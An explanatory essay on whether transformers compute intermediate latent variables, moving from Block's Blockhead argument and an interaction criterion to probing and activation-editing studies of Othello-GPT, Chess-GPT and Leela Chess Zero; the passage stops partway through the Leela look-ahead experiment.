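# Evidence that transformers compute intermediate latent variables during a forward pass

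## Blockhead, the interaction criterion and what happens in a forward pass

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, takes in text and assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that might come next. A forward pass is one run of the network, from the input text to those probabilities. Some questions seem to need a middle step. For example, a person asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas thinks of Texas and then of Austin. Language models answer many such questions without writing out any working. If a model does so by representing Texas internally and using that representation to reach Austin, then Texas is an intermediate latent variable. This is a quantity or concept that the model infers and represents on the way to an output, and that appears in neither the input nor anything the model writes.

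The model might instead have learned a direct association between the question and "Austin" from its training text. In the extreme case it would be a lookup table, which stores an output for each possible input. Such a model can behave exactly like one that computes an intermediate step, and philosophers were debating what follows from that decades before transformers existed.

### Block's machine

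In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argued against the idea that sensible behaviour is enough for intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason, not being smarter than other people. The idea grew out of the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block thought judges were too easy to fool, so he gave his opponents a stronger definition without a judge, under which a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to anything that anyone might say to it in a conversation.

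Then he described a machine that meets the definition. The set of all strings of sentences that people could type in an hour is enormous but finite. A large team goes through the set and keeps the strings that read as a conversation in which one party talks sensibly. The machine stores these strings. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine picks a random string that begins with A and types its second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine finds a string that begins with A, B, C and types its fourth sentence. It continues this way until the hour is up. In a simpler version, the team stores a tree with one prepared reply to each thing the judge might say at each point.

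Block wrote that this machine, which later writers nicknamed Blockhead, "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, somebody on the team thought of it. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it, a doctrine he called psychologism. On this view, two systems could have the same actual and potential behaviour even if only one of them thinks.

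Block argues in a footnote that Blockhead would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, because its information processing is of the most elementary sort. So a language model can't be distinguished from Blockhead just because nobody writes its replies into it by hand.

Size is a more serious difference. Block used an estimate of 10^30 grammatical English sentences of twenty words, assumed (arbitrarily, as he admitted) that 10^15 of them make sense, and allowed a hundred sentences per hour. That gives (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 hour-long strings, more than there are particles in the universe. Block needed only a logically possible counterexample, because he was arguing against a claim about the concept of intelligence. A real network could not store a table of that size. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, argue that language models are not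 literal Blockheads because there are limits on what they memorise and because they produce novel outputs.

That leaves open how a model answers any particular question. A model can store a great many pairs of questions and answers, and the one for Dallas could easily be among them. Millière and Buckner, in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), had earlier suggested treating Blockhead as a null hypothesis and looking for evidence to refute it. That seems the right approach to each case.

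Some dispute Block's verdict on his machine. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, argues that the table could be produced without a team of writers, by starting from a working computational model of a person's mind and applying automatic program transformations until only the table remains. He thinks that whatever mental states one grants to the original program, one should also grant to this optimised version. Another reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. If either objection holds, inner structure matters less to thought than Block supposed, but whether a given model has that structure is still a factual question.

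### The interaction criterion

Block did not try to specify fully what Blockhead's processing lacks. He spoke of a missing "richness", perhaps to do with abstract principles of learning and problem solving, and wished he could say more. He gives a better clue earlier in the same paper, where he sets out a plausible view of intelligence for which he thanks the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker. On this view, to be intelligent is to have beliefs, desires and other mental states that change in certain ways because of changes in one another and in sensory input. Block had drawn a related distinction in an earlier paper, *Troubles with Functionalism*. Behaviourism requires only the right relations between inputs and outputs, while functionalism also requires internal states with the right causal relations to other internal states.

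Frank Jackson discussed the problem in a 1993 essay, *Block's challenge*, and returned to it with David Braddon-Mitchell in the textbook *Philosophy of Mind and Cognition*. Their chapter *Four Challenges to Functionalism* (2007) describes a Blockhead whose whole life is run from a tree of possible stimuli and responses, stored on a chip inside it. One node of the tree is active at a time, and it lists possible inputs with a recorded output for each. Which node is active depends on the previously active node and the input that arrived, but the node's contents don't depend on anything that has happened to Blockhead since its creation. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson compare this to a roast duck recipe that ends by sending the cook to a separate sauce recipe but has no effect on what the sauce recipe contains.

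They argue that thinking works differently because the content of a thought typically depends on the content of earlier ones. A state is the belief that if P then Q partly because it tends to cause the belief that Q when combined with the belief that P.

That example illustrates nearly all of the interaction criterion, which requires that a thinking system's internal states jointly cause further internal states and behaviour, in ways that fit what those states represent. None of these philosophers uses this exact wording, but it stays close to their views. "Jointly" matters because neither belief would produce the conclusion alone. "Further internal states" matters because the system can go on to use the conclusion. The effect must also fit the content. If the two beliefs regularly caused an unrelated craving, they would be interacting, but not in a way that fits what they represent.

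A looser reading would require only that each internal state cause the next, through to the output. Blockhead passes that test, since each active node, together with the input, activates the next. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, shows how easy it is to find such chains. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine that moves between a limited number of states according to fixed rules, and Hilary Putnam had claimed that any ordinary object, even a rock, implements every such machine. Chalmers replied that the object's steps must be reliable, and must also be correct for inputs it never receives.

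Even then he found the requirement easy to meet. If a device that always outputs zero is given a dial and a record of all its inputs so far, then by the usual definition it implements a machine that tests each number for primality and outputs zero regardless of the result. A giant lookup table may qualify in the same way.

Chalmers's remedy is to describe a system's state as a list of parts, [S1, S2, …, Sn], each able to vary independently of the others. Each part has a rule that determines its next value from the current values of the parts and the input. A physical system runs the computation only if distinct parts of it affect one another as the rules specify. Chalmers was defining what it is to run a computation and did not ask what the parts represent, so the interaction criterion adds a requirement about content to his definition.

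Every neural network would satisfy the loose reading, including one that had memorised a list of questions and answers, because each layer causes the activity of the next.

The full criterion has limits. Block imagined a computer that reproduces a person's every word by calculating the paths of the elementary particles in that person's body. He thought it arguably unintelligent, even though it is nothing like a lookup table and its states constantly affect one another, so for him interaction would not be sufficient for thought. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson have in mind thoughts that follow one another over a life, and applying their point to successive layers within a single forward pass extends it beyond that. The criterion is best treated as a test that a thinker should pass, and Blockhead fails it.

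### A thousand cities and twenty questions

Suppose a system has to answer 20 questions about the state a city is in, such as its capital, governor or longest river. There are 1,000 cities and 50 states. A flat table has one entry for each city and question, or 1,000 × 20 = 20,000 entries. A system that first looks up the city's state has 1,000 entries for the cities' states and 50 × 20 = 1,000 for the answers about each state, or 2,000 in total.

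The two systems give the same answer to all 20,000 questions, so those questions can't tell them apart, but editing their stored entries can. In the second system, changing the one entry that places Dallas in "Texas" to "California" changes all 20 answers about Dallas. The state capital becomes Sacramento, the governor becomes California's, and so on. The flat table has no such entry. Changing its answer about the capital of Dallas's state leaves the other 19 as they were, so to get the same effect somebody would have to rewrite all 20, knowing beforehand what each should become.

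The second system also needs fewer new entries when it is extended. Adding a city takes one entry, compared with 20 in the flat table, and adding a question takes 50, compared with 1,000. McDermott gives a similar example from conversation. A judge says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. Blockhead's tree needs a separate copy of the rest of the conversation for Pradeep, Fred, Michio and every other name. If the name were stored in a single location, one copy would be enough. McDermott doesn't allow this device to anyone who claims to be building a pure lookup table, because a builder who uses such tricks has already started doing AI research, though of a poor kind.

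Both stages of the 2,000-entry system are also lookups. The criterion permits this; people also store facts. The system differs from the flat table because it first retrieves the state, then uses the state and the identity of the question together to determine the answer. Limited capacity gives some reason to expect that training will push a network towards this smaller arrangement, but it may not, since large models have room for plenty of redundancy. A network could retrieve the state for most cities and also store direct associations between question and answer for questions that appear often in its training text.

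### Inside a forward pass

A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-4's tokeniser splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The model has learnt a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token in its vocabulary. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector kept at each token's position that every layer reads from and adds to. The residual stream initially holds little more than the token's identity, but by the last layers it can hold a good deal of information about the passage so far.

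Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. An attention head computes a "query" from the vector at the current position, and a "key" and a "value" from the vector at every position it can draw on. In text-generating models, these are the current position and the earlier ones. The head scores the query against each key, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the residual stream at the current position. For example, a head can bring information from "class" to the position of "it" in the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy". Each layer has many heads working in parallel, which can track different relations between tokens.

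The other part, the MLP (for multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes every resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. The nonlinearity is important here. It allows the MLP to respond to a combination, such as "Texas" together with "capital", in a way that is not just the sum of its responses to the two. Leaving out some rescaling, and with x for the residual stream at one position, the usual layer amounts to two additions:

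x → x + attention(x and the earlier positions)

x → x + MLP(x)

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by an output matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. To produce longer text, the surrounding program picks a token, appends it and starts another forward pass.

So a model that writes out its working before it answers, called a chain of thought, can carry an intermediate step from one forward pass to the next as text. If a model uses Texas as an intermediate step but answers immediately, some layer has to write a representation of Texas into the residual stream early enough for a later layer to use it.

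During the forward pass, the weights, which are the numbers the model learnt in training, stay fixed. Only the activations, the numbers that flow through the network, vary with the input. Blockhead's tree is also fixed, and only its active node changes. A transformer can differ from Blockhead because its activations can have parts. If the stream carries "Texas" and "the question asks for a capital" as separate components, either can change without the other, and a later layer can respond to the pair. This is the sort of organisation that Chalmers required. The architecture allows it, but it takes an experiment to find out whether training has produced it in a given model for a given kind of question.

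### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a variable from a model's activations. They run the model on many prompts, save the residual stream at a chosen layer and position, and label each saved vector with the variable's value, such as the state. The probe, often a single matrix multiplication, learns to predict the label from the vector. The researchers then check its accuracy on vectors it wasn't trained on.

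High accuracy shows that a simple classifier can extract the information from the activations, but the information may be a by-product that no later layer uses. The probe may also be making the inference itself. Suppose the activations encode only the identity of the city. Given a thousand sufficiently distinct vectors, even a very simple probe can learn that Dallas goes with Texas and Oakland with California, and so output a state that the model never computed. Testing the probe on cities absent from its training data guards against that mistake, but it doesn't show that the model uses the information. In their 2026 survey, Millière and Buckner call this kind of decoding, on its own, "merely correlational".

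The logit lens needs no training. Researchers take the residual stream after some middle layer and apply the model's own output step to it, as if it were the final one, to see which words rank highest. If "Texas" ranks high halfway through the network and "Austin" only near the end, that suggests the model computed "Texas" as an intermediate step. But as with a probe, "Texas" might rank high and contribute nothing to "Austin". The method can also miss a concept, because it finds one only where the model represents it in roughly the form it would use to output the word, and middle layers need not do that. Failing to find a concept is therefore weak evidence that it is absent.

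To find out what information the model uses, researchers change an activation during a forward pass and let the remaining layers run. The simplest such intervention is erasure. Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 study in which Lasri and colleagues erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations, which impaired its ability to make verbs agree with their subjects. Another intervention, a swap, replaces the representation of one value with that of another, such as Texas with California. Erasure can spoil an answer simply by damaging the network, but a swap tests a specific prediction, that the answer will change from "Austin" to "Sacramento", which random damage would very rarely cause.

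Swaps can also mislead if they are made at too late a layer. Experimenters who copy activations from a prompt about Oakland into a prompt about Dallas may then copy the finished answer, "Sacramento", and the new output would not show that the model had represented the state. One way to address this is to insert the same California representation into prompts that ask different questions. If the model uses the state as an intermediate step, it should answer one prompt with California's capital and another with California's governor.

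### Four questions for each case

1. **Is the variable inferred, not merely copied from the input?** If the prompt contains the word "Texas", finding Texas in the activations is no surprise. The interesting finding is Texas in a model that has read only "Dallas".

2. **Does changing it change the output as the new value implies?** A drop in accuracy is not enough. Put California in place of Texas and the answer should be Sacramento.

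3. **Does it combine with another internal state?** A variable that leads straight to one output by itself could be a link in a bare causal chain. The criterion asks for joint effects, as when the state and the kind of question together fix the answer.

4. **Do different later operations use the same representation?** In the 2,000-entry system all 20 answers about Dallas run through a single entry. A network could instead hold a separate "Texas" for each kind of question, each with its own ready-made answer attached, and one successful swap on one question would not reveal the difference.

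## A board state inferred from lists of moves: Othello-GPT

The four questions are easiest to answer when the hidden variable can be worked out exactly, as the position in a board game can. A written record of a game lists only the moves, but anyone who knows the rules can work out the position from the moves. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on records of Othello games, then looked for the board state in its activations.

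### The game and the network

In Othello, two players share an 8×8 board and a set of discs that are black on one side and white on the other. The game starts with two discs of each colour in the centre. On each turn, a player places a disc on an empty square so that at least one of the opponent's discs lies in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The line may be horizontal, vertical or diagonal, and every enclosed disc flips to the player's colour. A player with no legal move passes.

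A disc can therefore change colour many times without anyone playing on its square. Suppose Black, who has discs on D4 and E5, opens at F4. The white disc on E4 now lies between F4 and D4, so it turns black. If White answers at F3, the same disc lies on the diagonal between F3 and the white disc on D5, so it turns white again. The record of these moves is "F4, F3". E4 will never appear in the record, because the four centre squares are full from the start.

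Li and colleagues' network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each playable square. They trained it only to predict the next move in a list, without giving it the board, the rules or any information about which squares are adjacent. They trained one version on 20 million synthetic games made of random legal moves, and another on most of a collection of about 140,000 championship games. On new games, the synthetic version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network.

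A network might get such a score by storing the games. To test this, the researchers removed every game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, and trained again. The new network's error rate on games it had never seen was still only 0.02%. Different lists of moves can lead to the same board, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, so some of the test positions may have come up in training through other lists. But the network receives only the lists, and a Blockhead-style tree of stored lists would have had no branch for these games.

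### Reading the board

Li and colleagues next trained linear probes and slightly larger nonlinear probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the residual stream after the latest move. Always guessing "empty" is wrong about half the time. The table gives the error rates of both types of probe at the best layer of each network.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
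|---|---|---|
| Untrained, random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on synthetic games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained network is a control for the probes. Its activations are a scrambled version of the move list, so a probe that could work out the flips itself should do well on them. The nonlinear probe did hardly better than the linear one on these activations, so its accuracy on the trained network must depend on something that training added.

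The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the nonlinear probe, rather than Othello-GPT, might still have computed the board from features the model learned in training.

### Changing one square

A better test is to change the network's internal representation of the board and see whether the predicted moves change to match. In each trial, the researchers take an unfinished game and choose one square whose colour they want to reverse, such as E6 from white to black.

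1. The network processes the list of moves as usual up to the fourth layer.

2. The nonlinear probe reads a board from the residual stream at the latest move. The researchers compare this with the board they want, B′, which differs only at E6. They then adjust the activation x in small steps to reduce the mismatch L, leaving the probe and the network's weights alone: x → x − α ∂L(probe(x), B′)/∂x, where α sets the size of a step.

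3. The next layer runs on the altered activation. It also draws on the positions of earlier moves, which still carry unaltered information, and this partly undoes the edit.

4. The researchers therefore repeat the adjustment after every remaining layer, making five adjustments in all.

5. If the edited board has N legal moves, they take the network's N highest-scoring moves and count the errors, both illegal moves included and legal moves left out.

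The procedure specifies only the colour of E6, not which moves that colour makes legal. If the right moves appear in the output, the link between the colour and those moves comes from the network.

Over 1,000 trials, the network's original predictions had an average of 2.68 errors when scored against the edited board. After the edit, the average was 0.12. Each wrong move counts as two errors because it also displaces a right one, so 0.12 is about six wrong moves per hundred trials.

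Another 1,000 trials used boards that no sequence of legal moves can reach. On these, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is the most important result against memorisation, because neither a store of move lists nor a store of whole boards built up in training would have an entry for such a board. The network must be computing the legal moves from smaller pieces of the board, in a combination that never appeared in training.

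The edits also provide evidence about whether internal states act jointly. In Othello, one square rarely determines by itself whether a move is legal. Turning E6 black makes a move legal only if the target square is empty and the rest of the line fits, so the same edit should have different effects in different positions. Li and colleagues examined this by changing each square in turn and recording how far the probability of one predicted move fell. In the synthetic network, the squares with the largest effects were almost always those that made the move legal. In the championship network, many other squares mattered too, which makes sense because strong players consider more of the board when choosing a move.

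### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the network represents the board linearly. It encodes each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. A black disc is therefore "mine" when Black is to move and "yours" one turn later. A year earlier, Li and colleagues had concluded from the poor performance of linear probes that the representation was nonlinear.

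The earlier linear probes missed this because they were trained to predict a disc's colour, which is the product of two variables. Let m be +1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours", and let t be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc's colour is then m × t, with +1 for black. A linear probe can only add up weighted inputs, and no weighted sum of m and t gives their product, though a nonlinear probe can learn it. With the new labels, Nanda and colleagues got up to 99.6% accuracy from linear probes, compared with 75% when they used black and white.

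This coding suits the task because the same weights have to predict moves for both players, and whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player about to move, not on their colour. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's past moves, and others that attend only to the opponent's.

The finding removes much of the doubt about the probes, because the flips are a nonlinear function of the move list and a linear probe has little power to compute them. But such a probe could still score well on squares that never flip, so *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares probe accuracy with how much of the board can be predicted from summaries of the moves that ignore flips. It concludes that the case for an internal board is strongest when squares are coded as "mine" or "yours".

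*How High Is 0.6?* also reports how Othello-GPT handles passes, when one player has no legal move and the other moves again. The move list doesn't mark passes, so a network that assumed the players alternate would predict moves for the player who has none. Othello-GPT's top prediction in these positions was legal 98.67% of the time.

With a linear code, editing a square takes one vector addition at each layer, x → x + αd, where d is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at that square. When Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc this way, average errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about as low as with the more elaborate method. Erasing a disc reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02. Baldwin (2024) repeated the linear edits with near-perfect results in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*. *MetaOthello* (2026) extended the edits to networks trained on more than one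 variant of the game, where directions from a probe for one variant worked almost as well on another.

Nanda and colleagues found another intermediate variable in the network, a direction that marks the discs flipped by the latest move. When they subtracted it for one of those discs, errors measured against the board without that flip fell from 1.69 to 0.49. Later layers therefore seem to use this information too, though this edit is less precise than editing the board state.

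### Where the network uses the board

Othello-GPT has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves, so the network can't update the board after every move within a forward pass, as a person following the game would. It has to work out the current position from the whole list of moves in a few parallel stages. Empty squares are easy to identify, because a square stays occupied once someone has played on it. Nanda and colleagues could read which squares were empty with 98.9% accuracy immediately after the first layer's attention step.

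Computing whose disc is on a square takes more layers. In a separate replication, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023), linear probes for the full board were 90.8% accurate after the first layer, 98.3% after the fourth and 99.5% in the last three.

They then edited one layer at a time to test where the network uses the board. From the same unfinished game they took two possible next moves, let the network process one of them, and changed the activations to encode the board that the other would have produced. If the network uses the board at that layer, its scores for the following move should then resemble those it gives after the other move. The edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits to the last two layers had no effect, although the probes were near their most accurate there. The network apparently no longer uses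 the board information that those layers contain.

Hazineh and colleagues also trained much smaller networks. One with a single layer and a single attention head still predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes could read much of the board from one-layer networks, but editing the represented board did not change the predictions to match, as expected in a network with no second layer to combine the squares. Predicting legal moves 95% of the time therefore doesn't show that a network uses a board representation. A network with four layers and one head gave results similar to those of the full-sized network.

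It is less clear whether the network uses the board state to find legal moves in the endgame. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which probes could read the whole board correctly with the earliest layer at which the network's own output step gave the right set of legal moves. From around move 30, the legal moves were often correct at an earlier layer than the board, even when the probes had to read only 90% of the board correctly, or only the squares needed to make each move legal. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so the network may have a simpler method that mostly depends on which squares are empty.

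Even so, Nanda and colleagues' vector edits worked after move 30, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Hazineh and colleagues had little success with late positions, but they edited only one layer, while Nanda and colleagues edited every layer. The most likely explanation is that the network has more than one way to compute its answer at this stage, and that one of them still uses the board state.

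### Does the network have a coherent board?

Predicting legal moves is a weak test of whether a network represents the board correctly. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a made-up version of Connect-4. Players drop discs into any of seven columns that isn't full, and each column has room for 1,000 discs. A program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, makes legal moves more than 99% of the time.

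Two stricter tests compare the continuations a network allows after different lists of moves. If two lists lead to the same board, the network should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different boards, it should pick out continuations that are legal on one and illegal on the other. Of the two versions of Othello-GPT, the championship network did badly, scoring 0.00 on the first test and 0.65 and 0.27 on two measures of the second. The synthetic network scored 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00.

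In a further test, they replaced some of each network's chosen moves with other legal moves as it played. With 10% replaced at random, the synthetic network still produced a fully legal game 97% of the time, compared with 5% for the championship network.

On Othello, this work supports an internal board in the synthetic network but counts against one in the championship network. The synthetic network, which passes the tests, is the one Nanda and colleagues used for their vector edits. The championship network was trained only on moves that strong players chose, so it may give low scores to legal but poor moves. That could account for part of its poor result on the first tests, but it doesn't explain why the network starts making illegal moves after an unusual legal one.

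A later study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), suggests that even networks trained on synthetic games may not rely on the board when they learn something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained networks on 20 million Othello games, then gave them a small amount of further training on an artificial task in which each board has a random label, 0 or 1. A network that relied on the board should give the same label to any two lists of moves that reach the same position. The transformer scored 0.703 on this test, and one with no previous Othello training scored 0.708.

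The pre-trained networks also tended to confuse different boards that had the same legal moves. When the researchers trained one type of network to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves. They described it as recovering "enough of" the board for its original task.

This result may not carry over to Othello-GPT, for two reasons. The networks' top predictions were legal only about 90% of the time, so they predicted legal moves less reliably than the network Li and colleagues studied. The test also measures what a network learns from further training, whereas the edits show what it uses when predicting moves. The result does count against the stronger claim that Othello training produces a general-purpose representation of the board that any new task can use.

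Yuan and Søgaard (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2, and recovered the board layout from them without labelled examples, with up to 99% accuracy. The models had also learnt similar features. These results make it less likely that the original finding was specific to one network, although recovering a layout doesn't show that a model uses it.

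### A board built from local rules

The remaining criticism is about how the network computes the board. It seems to use a large collection of rules, each tied to a few particular squares, rather than the single disc-flipping procedure a programmer would write and apply everywhere. Vafa and colleagues link their findings to reverse-engineering work from 2024 that found such "bags of heuristics" in Othello-GPT, and to similar work on arithmetic.

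One neuron in the second layer, for example, activates when the latest move is A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It shifts the representations of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours", which is usually correct from the next player's point of view after such a move. The rule doesn't apply to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board, and it sometimes gives the wrong answer, which later layers correct. The researchers thought a collection of independent rules was the best explanation, but they could not rule out that the network also has a more compact procedure.

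They found much the same in how the model predicts moves. Some neurons in the later layers respond to lines of discs that make a particular move legal. The board has 1,036 such patterns, and neurons in three of the layers detect about three quarters of them very accurately.

If this is right, Othello-GPT has nothing like a human player's general concept of flipping. But the example shows a local rule acting on a representation of the board. The neuron changes how three squares are represented, in the same "mine" and "yours" terms that the probes read and the vector edits alter, and later neurons respond to combinations of those squares. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), which looks for rules of this kind, still describes the network as first updating its board and then using it to predict legal moves. *exploring how othellogpt computes its world model*, based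 on a bachelor's thesis, likewise defines rules over the residual stream by a run of "mine" discs that ends at a "yours" disc.

The second step is also less crude than the word "heuristic" suggests. In Othello, a move is legal if its square is empty and at least one suitable line of discs leads away from it. Each line can be checked separately, so a complete set of detectors for the 1,036 patterns would apply the rule exactly. That set could be called a lookup table whose entries are arrangements of discs, which the network has had to infer. It resembles the state-to-capital stage of the 2,000-entry system. A table that went straight from move lists to legal moves would need an entry for every possible unfinished game.

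So a collection of local rules can satisfy the interaction criterion, which doesn't require the network to infer the squares by an elegant method. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) goes further and credits the network with "a systematic understanding" of the game. That claim is harder to defend if the network has to learn separate rules for A4 and for the same arrangement one row away.

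It is also uncertain how far the network represents the 64 squares as a single board. The edits don't require it to treat the squares as parts of one object, and a separate probe for each square can't show whether it does. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) distinguishes the concept of which square a disc is on from that of whose disc it is, and looks for structure shared by the separate directions. A network could have that shared structure and still compute the contents of each square with a different set of rules.

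## Chess models: the board, the players' skill and moves still to come

The weak results of the championship version of Othello-GPT left it unclear whether a network can learn a coherent representation of the board from games played by people. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that there were too few championship games. He trained two transformers, called Chess-GPT, on 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess, about 120 times the number of championship Othello games.

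The network receives the moves as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and its only task is to predict the next character. It has an 8-layer and a 16-layer version. In the larger version, 99.8% of moves were legal, and it scored 64% against the chess engine Stockfish at its weakest setting, which is roughly as strong as a person rated 1300. All 100 games in a random sample had diverged from every game in the training data by the tenth turn, so the network wasn't replaying stored games.

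### Deleting a piece

A chess square can be empty or hold one of six kinds of piece belonging to either player, which makes 13 possible states. Linear probes on the larger network classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 74.7% for the same network with random weights.

Karvonen tested whether the network uses this board by deleting pieces from it. In each of 5,000 positions, he took the piece that the network was about to move, such as a pawn on c2, and subtracted the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" from the residual stream, leaving the text of the game unchanged. He then sampled five moves and checked them against a board without that piece. The edit raised the share of legal moves from 40.5% to 92.0%. Without it, most of the illegal moves came from the network moving the missing piece.

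Removing a chess piece is an easier test than flipping an Othello disc. Most moves by other pieces stay legal when a pawn disappears, so a network that had only stopped moving the c2 pawn would do well. Karvonen also checked the edited network's moves against the original board, where 85.4% were legal. So at least 6.6% of the moves were legal only because the piece was gone, such as a queen moving to the empty c2. These moves are better evidence that the edit changed the board the network was using, because they show an effect on other pieces.

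The edit was crude and also made the positions of other pawns less distinct. Its success depended on the layer. In the smaller network, 85.5% of moves were legal after an edit to the fifth layer alone, compared with 42.5% after an edit to the last layer and 41.0% with no edit.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, are more sceptical. They trained 24 chess models, some on Karvonen's Lichess games, and wrote programs that play White against a model and try to provoke an illegal reply. One program always played the legal move that maximised the probability of the model's likeliest illegal reply. It succeeded in at least 97% of games against every model trained on random games, and none of the 24 models proved reliable.

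Another program chose the moves that made a board probe least accurate. If the models relied on the board state that the probe reads, these moves should have caused mistakes. But against the models trained on random games, the program was less effective than one that moved at random. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board states their probes extract have no causal role in most of the models. However, their probes read the last layer, where Karvonen's edit also had almost no effect. A network that uses the board in its middle layers could produce both results. The attacks show that these models, like the championship Othello-GPT, can make mistakes in unusual games.

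### Inferring how good the players are

Under the rules of chess, the list of moves determines the board position but not how strong the players are. Lichess gives each player an Elo rating, a number based on past results, but Karvonen left the ratings out of the training text. A network can therefore only estimate skill from the quality of the moves, and the estimate may be wrong, since strong players sometimes play badly. The network isn't explicitly trained to estimate skill, and doing so helps it predict moves only because strong and weak players tend to choose different moves in the same position.

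Karvonen trained probes on activations from turns 25 to 35 to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. The probes were 90.5% accurate on the larger network and 69.3% accurate on an untrained copy, so much of the accuracy doesn't depend on the network's training, which adds about 21 percentage points.

For the intervention, he averaged the network's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak players. The difference between the two averages is a "skill vector", which he added to the residual stream to raise the represented skill or subtracted to lower it. The larger network then played 5,000 games against Stockfish in each condition. In half of the conditions, the games started from boards reached by 20 random moves, counting both sides' moves.

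| Starting position | No change | Skill raised | Skill lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Karvonen suggested that the network scores poorly after random moves because it is imitating weak players, though shallow memorisation of familiar positions could also explain the low score. People who open with 20 random moves are probably bad at chess, so a good predictor of text should continue with bad moves. The skill probe classified 99.4% of these games as played by weak players, and raising the skill variable recovered about half of the lost performance. His post *Manipulating Chess-GPT’s World Model* leaves open whether the other half reflects a failure to generalise or a clumsy intervention.

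The increase is stronger evidence than the decrease, because merely damaging a network is unlikely to make it win two and a half times as often. The skill vector is the same in every position while the best move varies, so the vector can't contain the moves and must work by combining with information about the board. Karvonen suggests that the network works out the board and some candidate moves in parallel with the skill estimate, which then influences the choice among those moves in the last layers. His suggestion fits the finding that board probes were most accurate in the middle to late layers and skill probes in the last layer, but he didn't trace the connection between the skill estimate and the choice of move.

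Other chess networks, such as Maia-3 in *Chessformer* (2026), receive a rating as input. These networks don't have to infer skill, but researchers can still study how they combine it with the position. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) does this with forks, moves that attack two pieces at once. In positions where a fork was the network's top choice at every rating, the layers responsible for that choice were deeper after each of 18 increases in the rating. The rating seems to affect how the network arrives at a move even when the move stays the same.

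### A move that nobody has played yet

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a chess engine that searches possible continuations with guidance from a neural network. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela's transformer without the search, as it assigned a probability to each legal move in one forward pass. A slightly smaller Leela network has reached a Lichess rating above 2600 playing without search.

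Leela receives the board as input, with a separate residual stream for each of the 64 squares, so reading the position from its activations would show little. A move the player might make later is a more interesting variable. Jenner and colleagues count each player's moves separately, so the first move is the one to choose now, the second is the opponent's reply and the third is the player's next move. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Without the rook move, the knight move would just lose a piece.

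They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that seemed to require looking ahead. In each of these, Leela gave every one of the player's correct moves a probability of at least 50%, while a much smaller network gave each at most 10%. The opponent's reply also had to be fairly obvious, because otherwise there would be no single third move to look for.

For each puzzle, they made a second board that differed by one piece. They picked a difference that stopped Leela from favouring the original first move but hardly changed the small network's output. They then ran Leela on the original board and replaced the activation at one square, in one layer, with the activation from the altered board.

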